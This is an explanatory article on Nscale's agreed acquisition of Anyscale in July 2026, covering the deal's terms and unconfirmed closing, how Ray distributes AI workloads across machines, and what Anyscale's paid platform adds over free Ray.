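# Nscale's acquisition of Anyscale (July 2026)

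## The agreement of July 2026 and the two companies

Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) work. Anyscale is a San Francisco software company whose founders created Ray, an open-source program (free to use, copy and change) that spreads AI work over many computers. On 30 July 2026 the two companies announced that Nscale had agreed to buy Anyscale. They did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg News reported that it was about $1.65 billion. They expected to complete the sale before the end of the year, but as of 6 December 2026 no notice of completion had been found.

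### The basic terms

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and developers now train and run most models on GPUs. A large model usually needs more than one GPU, so data centres join many of them into a cluster, a group of networked computers that work together on one job or divide several jobs among them.

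Training builds a model by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring how far its output falls from the target and slightly adjusting its internal numbers. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with further data, such as a company's own documents, and usually takes far less computing. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, such as a chatbot's replies. A large training run can occupy thousands of synchronized GPUs for weeks, and one broken machine may halt it, while demand for inference rises and falls with the number of users. Reinforcement learning combines inference and training in one job, because the model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them, often with a simulated environment running alongside. In its statement on the sale, Anyscale gave this combination as one example of how much more complex AI systems have become.

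Many companies rent GPUs instead of buying them. A GPU cloud, which the press also calls a "neocloud", is a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing power. Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) lists CoreWeave and Nebius as Nscale's competitors in this business. A hyperscaler is one of the largest general cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rent out storage, databases and ordinary computing as well as GPUs.

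Nscale uses the word "hyperscaler" more loosely than usual. When Nscale (2026) announced a $2 billion funding round in March, it called itself an "AI infrastructure hyperscaler", and Anyscale's chief executive, Keerti Melkote, said the purchase would create "the first full-stack AI hyperscaler". By "full-stack", Nscale means that it supplies every layer itself, from electricity and buildings to chips and software. In the usual terms, Nscale is a GPU cloud, and a fairly small one so far.

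A single firm can also have several roles in this market. Microsoft is a hyperscaler, is one of Nscale's two largest customers, and works with Anyscale. In a November 2025 blog post, it presented Anyscale's paid software running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud (Microsoft, 2025).

### Buyer and seller

Nscale began as an offshoot of the Australian company Arkon Energy and has used its present name only since May 2024, according to Rijo (2026), *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, which draws on the documents Nscale filed for a planned share listing in New York. In the first half of 2026, it lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million. In September, it still had only five working facilities, in Ireland, Norway and Portugal, with 11 more projects in progress, according to Deutscher (2026), *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*. It had installed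 25,000 GPUs, roughly one in twenty of the 461,000 it counted as "active and contracted". Nscale also sold some software before it approached Anyscale. SiliconANGLE notes that it offers Kubernetes and Slurm, two open-source systems that assign the machines in a cluster to jobs, as managed services, which means that Nscale installs, runs and repairs them for the customer.

Anyscale is older and much smaller. Its law firm, Fenwick, dates it to 2019, and The Stack's *Scale up Nscale acquires Anyscale to bolster its neocloud software stack* reports that it had raised $259 million before the sale. Its founders had written Ray at the University of California, Berkeley. The company earns its money from the Anyscale platform, a service built on Ray, and its customers include the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the video-generation company Runway and Bedrock Robotics. It does not control Ray, which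 it gave in 2025 to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source AI software. Large companies also use Ray independently of Anyscale. In the foundation's announcement, Zhitao Li, a director of engineering at Uber, called Ray "a core part of our AI platform".

Anyscale reported growth of over 70% from one quarter to the next, its strongest quarter yet. Its revenue is not public, so the percentage gives little idea of the company's size.

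### What the companies announced

The announcement by Nscale (2026) describes a "definitive agreement", which is a signed, binding contract that sets the price and conditions of a sale. Ownership passes at the closing, once the parties have met those conditions. Until then, the buyer and the seller remain separate companies.

Under the agreement, all of Anyscale's staff, about 200 people in the United States, Europe and India, will move to Nscale. Anyscale will keep its brand and continue to serve its existing customers. They will still be able to choose the infrastructure they use, and "over time" they will also be able to run Anyscale's software on Nscale's machines. That wording implies that the two products had not yet been combined into a single offer in July. Anyscale wrote that after the closing, its platform will continue to run on all the major clouds and its customers will get access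 to "significant compute capacity" from Nscale.

Nscale also committed to joining the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts Ray and includes other companies that contribute to it. Anyscale says Nscale will join as a platinum member. Membership would not give Nscale ownership of Ray, which both companies say will remain open source.

Neither company said how long the separate brand or the free choice of cloud would last. Customers who depend on either would want it in their contracts, since a press release gives much weaker protection against a later change of plan. Nscale does have a commercial reason to let customers choose their cloud at first, because Anyscale's existing customers run its software on other companies' clouds and Nscale could hardly move them all to its own while most of its GPUs are still to come.

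Nscale put new customers first among its reasons for buying Anyscale. It named health care, e-commerce and robotics as fields where companies could use the combined service to process images and documents, fine-tune language models on their own data and run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). A wider customer base would matter because Nscale depends heavily on two buyers. According to its listing documents, as Rijo reports, contracts with Microsoft and with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made up as much as $88.4 billion, or about 85%, of the $103.4 billion that customers had committed to pay Nscale as of 31 August. Anyscale brings a different kind of customer, companies that need software to build or adapt their own models.

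Bloomberg reported a price of about $1.65 billion, citing one person familiar with the matter. Nscale declined to disclose the terms, according to Reuters. Other outlets repeated the figure, including The Stack and The Next Web's *Nscale owns the power and the data centres*, but both credit Bloomberg, so their reports rely on the same unnamed source. The companies did not announce whether Nscale would pay in cash, its own shares or both.

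### Whether the deal has closed

Nscale said in its release that the acquisition was subject to closing conditions and regulatory approvals, and that it expected the deal to close in the second half of 2026. Some of the coverage reads as though the sale were already complete. The Stack wrote that Nscale "has acquired" Anyscale, and The Next Web wrote in its headline that Nscale had "just bought the software too". Nscale itself used "Acquires" in the release's headline.

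The lawyers and analysts were more careful to distinguish the agreement from a completed acquisition. Fenwick, acting for Anyscale, calls the deal a "pending acquisition". Latham & Watkins (2026), acting for Nscale, confirmed on the day of the announcement that its client had entered into an agreement. Patience (2026) writes in *Nscale Acquires Anyscale* that the staff will join Nscale only "once the deal closes".

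Nscale did not name the approvals it needed. A US purchase of this reported size would normally require an antitrust filing and a waiting period. Because Nscale is British and Anyscale is an American technology business, the US government could also review the deal on national security grounds. Fenwick assigned specialists in antitrust and in trade and national security, and Latham & Watkins used regulatory lawyers in Washington and London and a sanctions and export controls team, which is consistent with both kinds of review. Large cross-border deals routinely involve such lawyers, however, so their presence does not show that any agency opened an inquiry.

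As of 6 December 2026, no completion notice or regulatory clearance had been found. The sale may nonetheless have closed, because Nscale had not yet listed its shares, and a private company can generally complete a purchase without announcing it that day. The best place to check is the amended prospectus that Nscale filed on 12 November, since a company preparing to sell shares would be expected to describe a purchase this important and its status. Until a closing is confirmed, it is accurate to describe Nscale as having agreed to buy Anyscale rather than as its owner.

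### The positions in dispute

The companies argue that AI software and the machines beneath it now work best when one supplier designs them together. Anyscale says the software has to account for a data centre's rack and network layout, the kinds of chip it holds and what happens when any part fails. A company that controls only one layer can improve only that layer. Melkote promised that the combination would run AI work "at greater scale and lower cost". Profit is another argument for the deal. The Next Web describes renting out GPUs by the hour as a commodity business, in which every competitor buys the same Nvidia systems, and sees better margins in the software that divides a job among thousands of chips.

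One objection is that Nscale could spend a great deal on software and still give customers no particular reason to rent its GPUs. Anyone, including other GPU clouds, can use Ray for free, and engineers from Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Red Hat and Alibaba contribute to it. Nscale would buy the paid platform, the engineering team and the customer relationships, but the companies have promised that the platform will keep running on other clouds, and competitors will be able to use any improvements to Ray that Nscale pays for. The companies answer that Ray's value comes from its openness, since other firms would have less reason to adopt or improve a standard that one supplier controlled.

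The other objection is that software does little to help Nscale pay for and finish its data centres, which is its most pressing problem. The Information's *How Nscale's Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* states that concern in its title. Nscale's debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $5.5 billion on 30 September 2026, according to preliminary figures in *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). At the time of the November filing, only about $6.4 billion of its $105.8 billion in signed contracts was active. Its agreements with Anthropic, worth up to $44.6 billion, still had no committed financing when Nscale filed its first public prospectus in September. The timing also matters for Anyscale, because its customers need working computers now and Nscale's largest deployment, a site for Microsoft in West Virginia, will not begin until 2027.

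## How Ray runs one program on many machines

Most AI developers write in Python, and an ordinary Python program runs on one computer. When the work outgrows that computer, someone has to write more code to divide it up, move data over the network and keep the program running when a machine fails. Ray supplies that code. The developer marks which parts of the program can run elsewhere, and Ray finds machines for them. One of Ray's advantages, according to *Chrono::Ray* (2026), a paper on running mechanical simulations in bulk, is that the same program works on a laptop and on a large cluster without changes.

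### Stages that need different hardware

Much AI work alternates between central processing units (CPUs) and GPUs. A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor, and it usually has several cores that can each work on a separate task. CPUs download files, decompress them and save results, while GPUs run the model. A job that sharpens old videos, for instance, decodes each file on CPUs, runs the model on a GPU and compresses the result on CPUs again.

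Suppose one CPU core takes 50 milliseconds to decode an image, which turns a compressed file into pixel values, and a GPU takes 5 milliseconds to run the model on it. One core decodes 20 images a second, so a machine with four cores and one GPU decodes 80. The GPU could process 200 images a second, so it is busy only 40% of the time. It would take ten cores to keep the GPU fully busy, so the other six have to be on other machines.

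The six borrowed cores send 120 decoded images a second over the network. If each image has a million pixels at three bytes per pixel, that is 360 megabytes a second, or nearly 3 gigabits. A data-centre network can carry this, but it is still worth shrinking the images to the size the model needs before sending them.

Luan, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a test very close to this example in *The Streaming Batch Model for Efficient and Fault-Tolerant Heterogeneous Execution*. They classified videos on a rented machine with one GPU and four virtual CPUs (the units in which clouds rent out processor time, each often half a core). It handled 6.2 videos a second, limited by the CPUs. Adding a machine with eight virtual CPUs and no GPU raised the rate to 21.7, which was 94% of the most the GPU could do. Before the change, the GPU must have been running at a little over a quarter of its capacity.

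Larger GPU servers have more CPU cores, but also more GPUs that need data from them. *Architecting Data Pipelines for Multimodal Datasets at Scale*, an Anyscale blog post (Sarieddine, 2026), lists two of Amazon's eight-GPU machines, one with 12 virtual CPUs per GPU and the other with 24. That can be plenty for text that needs little preparation, but it is too few for decoding video frame by frame.

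An older way to use separate CPU machines is to prepare and save all the data before starting the GPU job. Sarieddine estimates how long this would take for 500 terabytes of raw data that doubles in size when decoded. With 32 CPU machines and eight GPU machines, reading and writing alone would take about 16.5 hours, and one group of machines or the other would be idle throughout. Engineers can inspect saved data and run the model on it again, but many training jobs alter their images at random on every pass, so they would use each saved copy only once.

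### A short Ray program

The image job looks like this in Ray. The names `read_pixels`, `load_model` and `paths` stand for the developer's own code and list of files.

```python
import ray
ray.init()

@ray.remote
def decode(path):
    return read_pixels(path)

@ray.remote(num_gpus=1)
class Labeller:
    def __init__(self):
        self.model = load_model()

    def label(self, pixels):
        return self.model(pixels)

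labeller = Labeller.remote()
images = [decode.remote(p) for p in paths]
labels = [labeller.label.remote(i) for i in images]
print(ray.get(labels))
```

A task is a function that Ray runs in a separate process, often on another machine. The line `@ray.remote` makes `decode` a task, and the program then calls it with `decode.remote(p)` instead of `decode(p)`. A task keeps nothing in memory between calls, so Ray can run each call on any free core.

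An actor is an object that stays in one process and keeps its state between calls. `Labeller` is an actor because loading a large model into a GPU can take minutes, and the program should do that once rather than for every image. The setting `num_gpus=1` reserves a GPU for as long as the actor exists. According to Ray's *Key Concepts*, the scheduler uses such requests to choose a machine, and they can be for CPUs, GPUs or resources the developer defines.

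A future is a reference to a result that may not exist yet. Each call to `decode.remote` returns one immediately, so the program can issue a thousand decoding calls without waiting for any of them. It then passes the futures to `label`, and Ray uses them to track which image each labelling call depends on. The program waits only when it calls `ray.get` to retrieve the actual values.

### What happens when the program runs

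Suppose the program starts on machine A, which has four cores and the GPU, and machine B has six cores. Ray calls the process that runs the main program the driver.

1. The driver requests a `Labeller`. Ray finds the free GPU on A and starts a worker process there, which loads the model.
2. The driver requests a core for the first `decode` call from the scheduler on A. Every machine has its own scheduler, which keeps track of what is free there. While A has a free core, its scheduler lends the driver a worker process. When all four are busy, it redirects the driver to B. The driver holds on to a borrowed worker for a while and can send it further calls without going through a scheduler again.
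3. A worker on B decodes an image. The pixels take up a lot of space, so the worker puts them in B's object store, an area of memory that all the Ray processes on a machine share, and the driver receives only their location. Small results, such as the label "cat", go straight back to the driver.
4. Once the image exists, the driver sends the `label` call to the actor. A's object store copies the pixels from B, and the actor reads them from there. No process may change an object after writing it to the store, so two copies can never disagree.
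5. The actor labels the images one at a time, and `ray.get` collects the answers.

The program is correct but crude. An actor handles one caller's requests in the order they arrive, so a slow first image delays the ones behind it. A developer can avoid this with `ray.wait`, which returns whichever results are ready first. The program also lets decoded images pile up if the decoders are faster than the GPU, and 10,000 waiting images of a million pixels each would fill 30 gigabytes of memory. GPUs also work more efficiently on batches than on single images. Developers can fix these problems by hand or use one of the libraries that come with Ray.

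### When a machine fails

If B loses power, the images in its object store are lost. The driver still has a record of the function and input that produced each image, so it can run `decode` again on another machine. Computer scientists call this record the lineage of the data. If the input is lost too, Ray first recreates it in the same way. Ray therefore doesn't need to back up every intermediate result, and it repeats only the lost work.

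It also depends on the developer writing the function so that running it twice gives the same result and does no harm. Decoding an image twice is harmless, but a task that charged a customer's card would charge it again.

Actors are harder to recover. Ray can restart `Labeller` and reload its model without losing anything, because labelling does not change the model. But an actor that has been training a model for three hours would lose all three hours of learning unless the program had saved a copy of its state, called a checkpoint, along the way. If the driver fails, the whole program ends.

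Luan and colleagues tested recovery on their video job by shutting off the extra CPU machine after ten minutes and reconnecting it a minute later. The processing rate fell to what the GPU machine could handle alone, then recovered, and the job never stopped. In comparison, a version that saved its progress every five minutes and restarted from the last save made no further progress until the 18th minute.

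### The reinforcement-learning problem behind Ray

In *Ray* (2017), the founding paper from Berkeley, Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues wanted to make reinforcement learning practical on large clusters; they did not have image labelling in mind. The simulations in which a model practises vary enormously in length. Simulating a chess move takes a few milliseconds, while simulating a scene for a self-driving car can take minutes. The results determine what the program should run next.

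The team had begun two years earlier with an add-on for Spark, a popular system for processing large data sets. Spark finishes every task in one stage before it starts the next, so one long simulation can hold up thousands of short ones. Other software trained models well or served finished models well, but did not combine training and serving with simulation. Researchers therefore kept building a new system for each project.

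Moritz and colleagues also needed to schedule tasks quickly. If tasks last 5 milliseconds, one core completes 200 a second, and a cluster of 200 machines with 32 cores each completes 1.28 million a second. A single central scheduler could not assign tasks that fast. In their design, each machine had a scheduler that kept the tasks that arose there unless its queue was too long or the machine lacked something the task needed, such as a GPU. It passed the other tasks to a global scheduler, which sent each one to the suitable machine with the shortest estimated wait. The estimate was the length of the machine's queue times the average task duration, plus the time to copy the task's inputs there.

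Ray recorded every task and the location of every object in a central database called the global control store, which was split among several servers and duplicated. Because this database held all the records, any other part of Ray could crash, restart and continue from where it had stopped.

The paper traces how Ray adds two numbers when *a* is on one machine and *b* is on another. The global scheduler looks up both locations in the database and sends the task to the machine with *b*. That machine looks up *a*, copies it, adds the numbers and stores the answer. The database then notifies the first machine, which copies the answer back. The paper's diagram shows this in sixteen numbered steps, but most tasks take far fewer because they run on the machine that submitted them.

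In Ray's best-known test, 100 machines finished 100 million tasks in 54 seconds, or more than 1.8 million a second. The tasks were empty and did not depend on one another, so the test measured how fast Ray schedules and tracks tasks. The paper acknowledges that programs whose tasks wait for data or for each other will not scale as well.

The tests on real learning problems are more informative. One trained a simulated human figure to walk using evolution strategies, a method that tries many random variations of a model and moves towards those that score well. On 8,192 cores, the Ray version took a median of 3.7 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the best published result. The special-purpose system used for comparison could not finish on 2,048 cores. In a second test, with a different learning method, Ray outperformed a carefully tuned program. It used far fewer GPUs because it could run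 the simulations on machines without GPUs.

Ray brought no speed gain in plain training, where every GPU did the same work in step. On an image model, it matched Horovod, a specialised tool, and came within 10% of the system built into Google's TensorFlow. Ray's advantage came from jobs that mix different kinds of work, so a large improvement quoted by a supplier may not apply to plain training.

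In its coverage of the Nscale deal, SiliconANGLE reported that Ray puts models and their data on the same machine to save network traffic. This is roughly true of tasks. Moritz and colleagues found that sending tasks to the machine that held their data kept delays flat as inputs grew, while ignoring location made delays 10 to 100 times longer for inputs of 10 to 100 megabytes. But an actor cannot move once it has started, so a model loaded in an actor stays on its machine and the data is sent to it.

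### The ownership design of 2021

The central database slowed Ray down because Ray had to write to it before starting each task, and the trip over the network could take a good part of the time a very short task needed. Machines also still had to coordinate with one another to notice failures. *Ownership* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes a first fix, in version 0.7, that used leases. Each machine kept renewing a claim on the tasks it was running, and the others treated an expired claim as a failure. Tasks started faster, but recovery was slow because no machine could rerun a task until the claim on it expired.

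The 2021 design removes most of the central records. The process that calls a task owns the result and keeps its record in its own memory. In the image program, the driver owns every image and every label. This works well because programs mostly use a result close to where they asked for it. If one driver cannot keep up, its tasks can launch other tasks and own their results, which spreads the bookkeeping over more processes.

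In tests by Wang and colleagues, ownership cut the average delay before a task started by a factor of 1.6 compared with the two earlier designs. They also ran an image-recognition service at 2,300 requests a second. The typical request took 54 milliseconds with either ownership or central records, but the slowest took 108 milliseconds with ownership and one second with central records, a difference that matters when people are waiting for the response.

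The system is weakest when an owner fails, because the owner's records are lost too. Ray then discards the results it owned and the tasks that were using them, and the process that called the owner restarts it. On a live video job, recovery took 1.9 seconds after an ordinary worker failed and 8.8 seconds after an owner failed. Saving a checkpoint every second cut the recovery time for an owner to 1.1 seconds.

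Ray has used this design since version 1.0. Wang and colleagues add that few users relied on the automatic rerunning of lost work, partly because many applications had their own recovery needs. Users valued that Ray was fast, detected failures promptly, and freed memory at the right time.

### What the libraries add

Tasks, actors and objects make up Ray Core. Few teams want to write everything at that level, so the project includes libraries for common jobs. Ray's summary lists five: Data, Train, Tune, RLlib and Serve.

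Ray Data does what the image program did, with better control. The developer lists the stages and what each one needs, and the library divides the data into blocks, by default of up to 128 megabytes, and passes them along as they become ready. Ray originally released a task's output only when the whole task had finished, so Luan and colleagues had to change Ray itself to let a task release its output piece by piece. Their scheduler favours whichever stage has the least finished output waiting, so it gives decoding more cores when the GPU is short of images and pauses decoding when decoded images pile up. In one test, where the videos became sharper partway through and so slower to decode, this method got 28% more done than a fixed division of the cores.

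Ray Data has had trouble managing memory. Anyscale's *Ray Data 2.56*, a 2026 post about a new version, says that users of earlier versions often reported crashes because the tasks running on a machine needed more memory in total than it had. The scheduler counted cores but had no good estimate of how much memory each task would need. The new version can set aside 4 gigabytes per core. In Anyscale's own test, which transcribed audio on eight machines, memory failures fell from more than 300 to none, and the running time fell from 1,055 seconds to 447. Ray Data had also been undercounting the data that training jobs load in advance, so it slowed the earlier stages too late. Anyscale left the full fix for version 2.57.

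Some jobs need more structure than Ray Data offers. A PDF may have three pages or three thousand, and a GPU works best on batches that mix pages from many documents. With Ray Data, the application must label each page with its document and page number, then regroup them all later. *RayOrch* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built on top of Ray by a team from Peking University, Tencent and elsewhere, that keeps these records itself and completes each document as soon as its last page is done. The system took 13.1% less time than Ray Data on one document-reading job and 16% less on another.

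*Exoshuffle* (2022) is an earlier case of the same approach. A shuffle regroups data across a cluster, for example to put all of one customer's records on one machine. Big-data systems usually have shuffling built in, but *Exoshuffle* rebuilt known shuffle methods as a library on Ray, with about a tenth of the code.

Ray Train runs training on many GPUs. It starts the worker processes, divides the data among them, and restarts them from a checkpoint after a failure. Ray Tune launches many training runs with different settings and compares the results. RLlib contains ready-made reinforcement-learning methods and is the closest to Ray's original purpose. Ray Serve keeps copies of a finished model running, divides incoming requests among them, and adds or removes copies as demand changes. Since Ray 2.51, released in late 2025, Ray Serve can adjust the number of copies of all the models in an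 application together, which helps when a request passes through several of them.

### Large models

When a large language model does not fit on one GPU, engineers divide the big tables of numbers in each layer among several GPUs or give each GPU a different group of layers. Ray leaves the calculations to other software. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray to Deliver a Unified Open Source AI Compute Stack* describes the usual arrangement, in which developers build models with PyTorch, run them with vLLM, and use Ray to spread the work over machines. vLLM is an open-source program that generates text efficiently by handling many requests together.

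To serve a model too big for one GPU, Ray reserves a group of GPUs, starts a vLLM process on each and treats the group as a single copy of the model. Ray 2.50, released in October 2025, extended this to batch jobs in which one copy spans several machines. According to Sarieddine, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses Ray to process 200 terabytes of images and text in a single job, with a model that has 10 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) and is split among GPUs.

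Preparing training data is another large use of Ray. *Summer-22B* (2026), a paper on a video-generating model, describes one run that took about 100 hours on 20 machines with ten GPUs each. Each Ray actor downloaded, processed and uploaded clips at the same time, so that neither the network nor the GPUs waited for the other.

Reinforcement learning has come back too, now as a way to improve language models after their initial training. In a typical round, several copies of the model run on GPUs and write answers to a set of problems. CPU tasks score the answers, for example by running the code the model wrote to see whether it works. PyTorch processes on other GPUs then adjust the model, and the new version replaces the copies that write answers. Answers can range from a sentence to many pages, so the pieces of work finish at unpredictable times, as the simulations did in 2017. Nvidia's featured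 talk at the August 2026 Ray conference was about training its open Nemotron model this way, across CPUs and GPUs.

Replacing the model each round exposes a limit in Ray's original design. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Ray's object store is in main memory, so data on one GPU has to be copied to main memory, sent across the network and then copied to the other GPU. Ray 2.50 introduced an early version of direct transfer between GPUs, which Ray's documentation still labels experimental. A related feature, which Ray's *Releases* dates to March 2025, lets Ray plan once for programs that repeat the same steps many times. This brings the overhead below 50 microseconds, compared with about a millisecond for an ordinary task in the 2021 tests.

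### Kubernetes and Slurm

Ray works at a different level from the managed Kubernetes and Slurm services that Nscale already sells.

Kubernetes keeps programs running. A team describes what it wants, such as five copies of a web service with two cores each, and Kubernetes chooses the machines, starts the copies and replaces any that stop. It runs each program in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, manages a queue of jobs. A researcher submits a script that asks for, say, 16 machines for 12 hours. Slurm holds the request until 16 machines are free, runs the script and releases the machines at the end.

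Both assign whole machines, or fixed shares of them, to whole programs. They have no information about the functions inside a Python program, so neither could send one image to a spare core on another machine for decoding. Ray does that, but only within the machines allocated to it, so it usually runs together with the older systems.

On Kubernetes, an add-on called the Ray operator sets up Ray. *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) used it to train small image and language models while studying how much power such work draws. The researchers stored their code in the cluster and described each run as a "RayJob", and the operator scheduled the runs and managed the machines' resources. If a Ray program later needs six more cores, Ray can request another container, which Kubernetes provides if the cluster has room. On Slurm, the script starts Ray on each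 assigned machine and then launches the program. The number of machines usually stays fixed until the job's time runs out, so a developer has to guess the right mix of CPUs and GPUs in advance.

When a server fails during training, Kubernetes or the cloud provider supplies a new machine, and Ray restarts the lost work on it. SiliconANGLE described this less precisely, writing that Ray can replace the failed server. A team that runs only one big PyTorch training job may not need Ray for this, since Slurm by itself can start PyTorch on every machine.

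Kubernetes and Slurm also count a GPU as taken once a program has reserved it. In the image example, both would list the GPU as fully in use even though it was idle 60% of the time. Without Ray, an engineer would have to write the code to find the six extra cores.

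## What Anyscale sells and what it does not own

Ray is free, so Anyscale makes money by selling a service that starts Ray clusters, keeps them running, records what they do and controls who can use them. It also sells a faster version of Ray whose code it keeps private. Nscale has agreed to buy that business, but the sale does not include Ray itself.

### From a Berkeley laboratory to a company

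Robert Nishihara and Philipp Moritz began writing Ray as graduate students in RISELab, a computing research group at Berkeley, where Ion Stoica is a professor. Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica recall in *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (2025) that they wanted to work on AI but spent most of their time building the systems to run it on many computers. The Ray team first tried to build on Spark, a data-processing system that earlier students in the lab had created. Stoica had already co-founded Databricks, which sells a managed service that grew out of Spark, and been its first chief executive. According to standout.work, he also co-founded Conviva, a company that measures the quality of video streams.

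The three started Anyscale in 2019 on much the same plan, but few companies needed it yet. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, was the first to rely on Ray for a large live service, and Uber and Pinterest followed. Most others had no AI job too big for one computer. Anyscale recalled in 2024 that people in those years most often asked whether a single machine was enough.

ChatGPT changed that, and Anyscale first tried to profit from the new demand by selling access to language models. In September 2023, it launched Anyscale Endpoints, which let developers send requests to popular open models that Anyscale hosted for all its customers (Anyscale, 2023). It advertised the service as ten times more cost-effective. A companion product, Private Endpoints, let companies host the models themselves.

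The shared service lasted less than a year. In June 2024 Anyscale folded both products into its main platform, and its *Query a model* told users that shared access would end on 1 August. After that, customers had to run models on dedicated machines, with GPUs billed by the second. This was a big change for small users, who had paid nothing between requests and now had to pay for a GPU for as long as it was on. Anyscale gave no reason in the notice. It may have withdrawn because many companies were by then selling access to the same open models, with little except price to set them apart.

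On 31 July 2024, the day before shared access ended, Anyscale named Keerti Melkote as chief executive. Melkote had founded Aruba Networks, a maker of wireless networking equipment, in 2001 and took it public in 2007. Hewlett-Packard bought Aruba in 2015. *Anyscale, software provider for OpenAI and other major firms, hires new CEO* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the price was $3 billion and that Anyscale wanted Melkote to increase sales. Nishihara, the previous chief executive, moved to working on product strategy and with customers. Stoica remained executive chairman.

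### Starting and watching clusters

Developers use the Anyscale platform in three main ways, according to its documentation. A workspace is a cluster for writing and testing code. A job runs a program to completion, once or on a schedule. A service uses Ray Serve to keep a model ready to answer requests from the public or other software.

In each case the customer chooses the types of machine and a container image with the necessary software. Anyscale then requests the machines, starts Ray on them and shuts them down afterwards. SiliconANGLE reports that a cluster can be ready in under a minute. Large ones take longer, but Anyscale wrote in 2024 that its customers were starting clusters of 5,000 machines in minutes. A data job can begin on the first machines while the rest are still starting, and several jobs can use one cluster in turn, which avoids setting it up again.

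Ray is free and comes with a tool for launching clusters on the big clouds, and a Ray operator is available for Kubernetes. But a team still has to write the configuration, find out why a machine failed to join, install new versions and shut down idle GPUs. Anyscale's *Intro to Ray*, a guide that promotes the company's paid platform, lists collecting logs, upgrading clusters and sharing them between teams as common difficulties. A large company may be happy to do this work itself. One of Amazon's data teams built its own management layer for Ray in 2021 because, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Anyscale Platform*, neither Anyscale's platform nor Amazon's managed version of Ray existed yet.

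The main convenience for developers is the workspace, where Anyscale installs the same packages on every machine. Developers can launch a trial job or service from it to check that their code will work in production. Users of free Ray usually either build a container image themselves or list the packages in their program for Ray to install, then connect their own editor to the cluster. Anyscale also supplies instructions that help AI coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, write, deploy and debug Ray programs. Anyone can give the same agents Ray's public documentation, but it doesn't include instructions specific to Anyscale.

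Anyscale's monitoring is harder to replace. Ray has a free dashboard, but it runs on the cluster's main machine, called the head node, and disappears when the cluster shuts down. To find out later why a job failed, an engineer must either keep the cluster running and pay full price for its GPUs, or set up other software beforehand to collect the records. Anyscale keeps training logs for 30 days if the customer turns on log collection. Its dashboards also show how each stage of a data job is performing, and CPU and GPU activity during training.

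This advantage may shrink. Anyscale reports that outside engineers have helped improve the Ray History Server, an open-source tool for examining clusters that have shut down.

### A private version of Ray

Clusters on the platform run the Anyscale Runtime, a proprietary version of Ray with extra features. Anyscale has also marketed its improved Ray as RayTurbo, the name it uses in *The Unified AI Platform*. The Runtime accepts the same commands as free Ray, so a customer can move a program from one to the other without rewriting it. A customer who leaves Anyscale keeps the program but loses the Runtime's extra features and may have to write replacements.

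Some of the additions handle failures that free Ray leaves to the developer. For example, free Ray cannot continue a program after its driver fails. With the Runtime, a data-processing job can save its progress and continue after losing the driver, the head node or the entire cluster. A developer using free Ray can get a similar result by recording which files are finished and skipping them on the next run. This is easy when each input file produces one output file, but much harder when the job combines data from many files.

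A related problem in training is that a checkpoint of the model may not record its place in the current epoch, which is one pass through all the training data. Without that record, if a machine fails 15 hours into a 20-hour epoch, the team can restart the epoch, which repeats the first 15 hours of examples, or write code to skip them. The Runtime resumes at the exact example where training stopped, so the model trains on each one once per epoch.

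Anyscale also offers elastic training, in which a job continues with fewer machines after a failure and expands again when replacements arrive. Without it, a team has to wait for a new machine or restart the job on a smaller cluster. Elastic training is useful on discounted machines that clouds can take back at short notice. Anyscale lists it among the features that go beyond open-source Ray Train.

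In one of its experiments, Anyscale found that it could get more copies of Llama-3-70B, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, running 5.1 times faster than open-source Ray could. A ten-minute wait would fall to about two minutes, which matters when demand suddenly jumps, but copies that are already running answer no faster. A team using free Ray can prepare for such jumps by keeping spare copies running, but it then pays for GPUs that are idle most of the day.

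The Runtime also includes a reinforcement-learning method, InfiniteAPPO, that spreads communication over the cluster to avoid bottlenecks. It is still a test version, and customers have to ask Anyscale's support staff for it. People who use Ray for free have the ordinary version of the method in RLlib.

### Running in the customer's own account

Anyscale can host everything itself, and new users often start that way. Companies with sensitive data usually want their clusters in their own cloud account, so for them Anyscale splits the platform in two. The control plane takes instructions, schedules jobs and keeps records, while the data plane does the computing.

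According to Microsoft, the control plane in the Azure version runs in Anyscale's account and the Ray clusters run in the customer's. A small program in the customer's account, the Anyscale operator, carries out the control plane's instructions. Anyscale introduced the operator for companies that already have their own Kubernetes clusters. For ordinary cloud machines, Anyscale described a different arrangement in 2024, in which the customer gives the control plane limited rights to start and stop machines in the customer's account.

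Under Anyscale's 2024 rules, logs from a customer's own code stay in the customer's account, but system logs, processor and memory use, job start times and the list of software packages a job needs go to Anyscale's control plane. A bank could therefore keep its customer records to itself, but it would still depend on Anyscale's systems to start new clusters.

Free Ray runs entirely in the user's account, and no outside company needs access to it. But the user gives up the convenience of the control plane and has no supplier to call when something breaks.

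The paid platform adds most in access control. An administrator can give people different roles, connect the platform to the company's usual sign-on system and set budgets. On Azure, separate users, projects or types of work can have their own identities, so a training job can be limited to reading its own data. Free Ray has no comparable system of roles, so a team has to put each cluster on a private network, control who can reach that network and usually run separate clusters for groups that should not see each other's work.

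### Clusters left open to the internet

Many users have not done this. Ray's designers assumed it would run on a private network, and for most of Ray's history a cluster would execute code from anyone who could reach it, including strangers if the cluster was exposed to the open internet.

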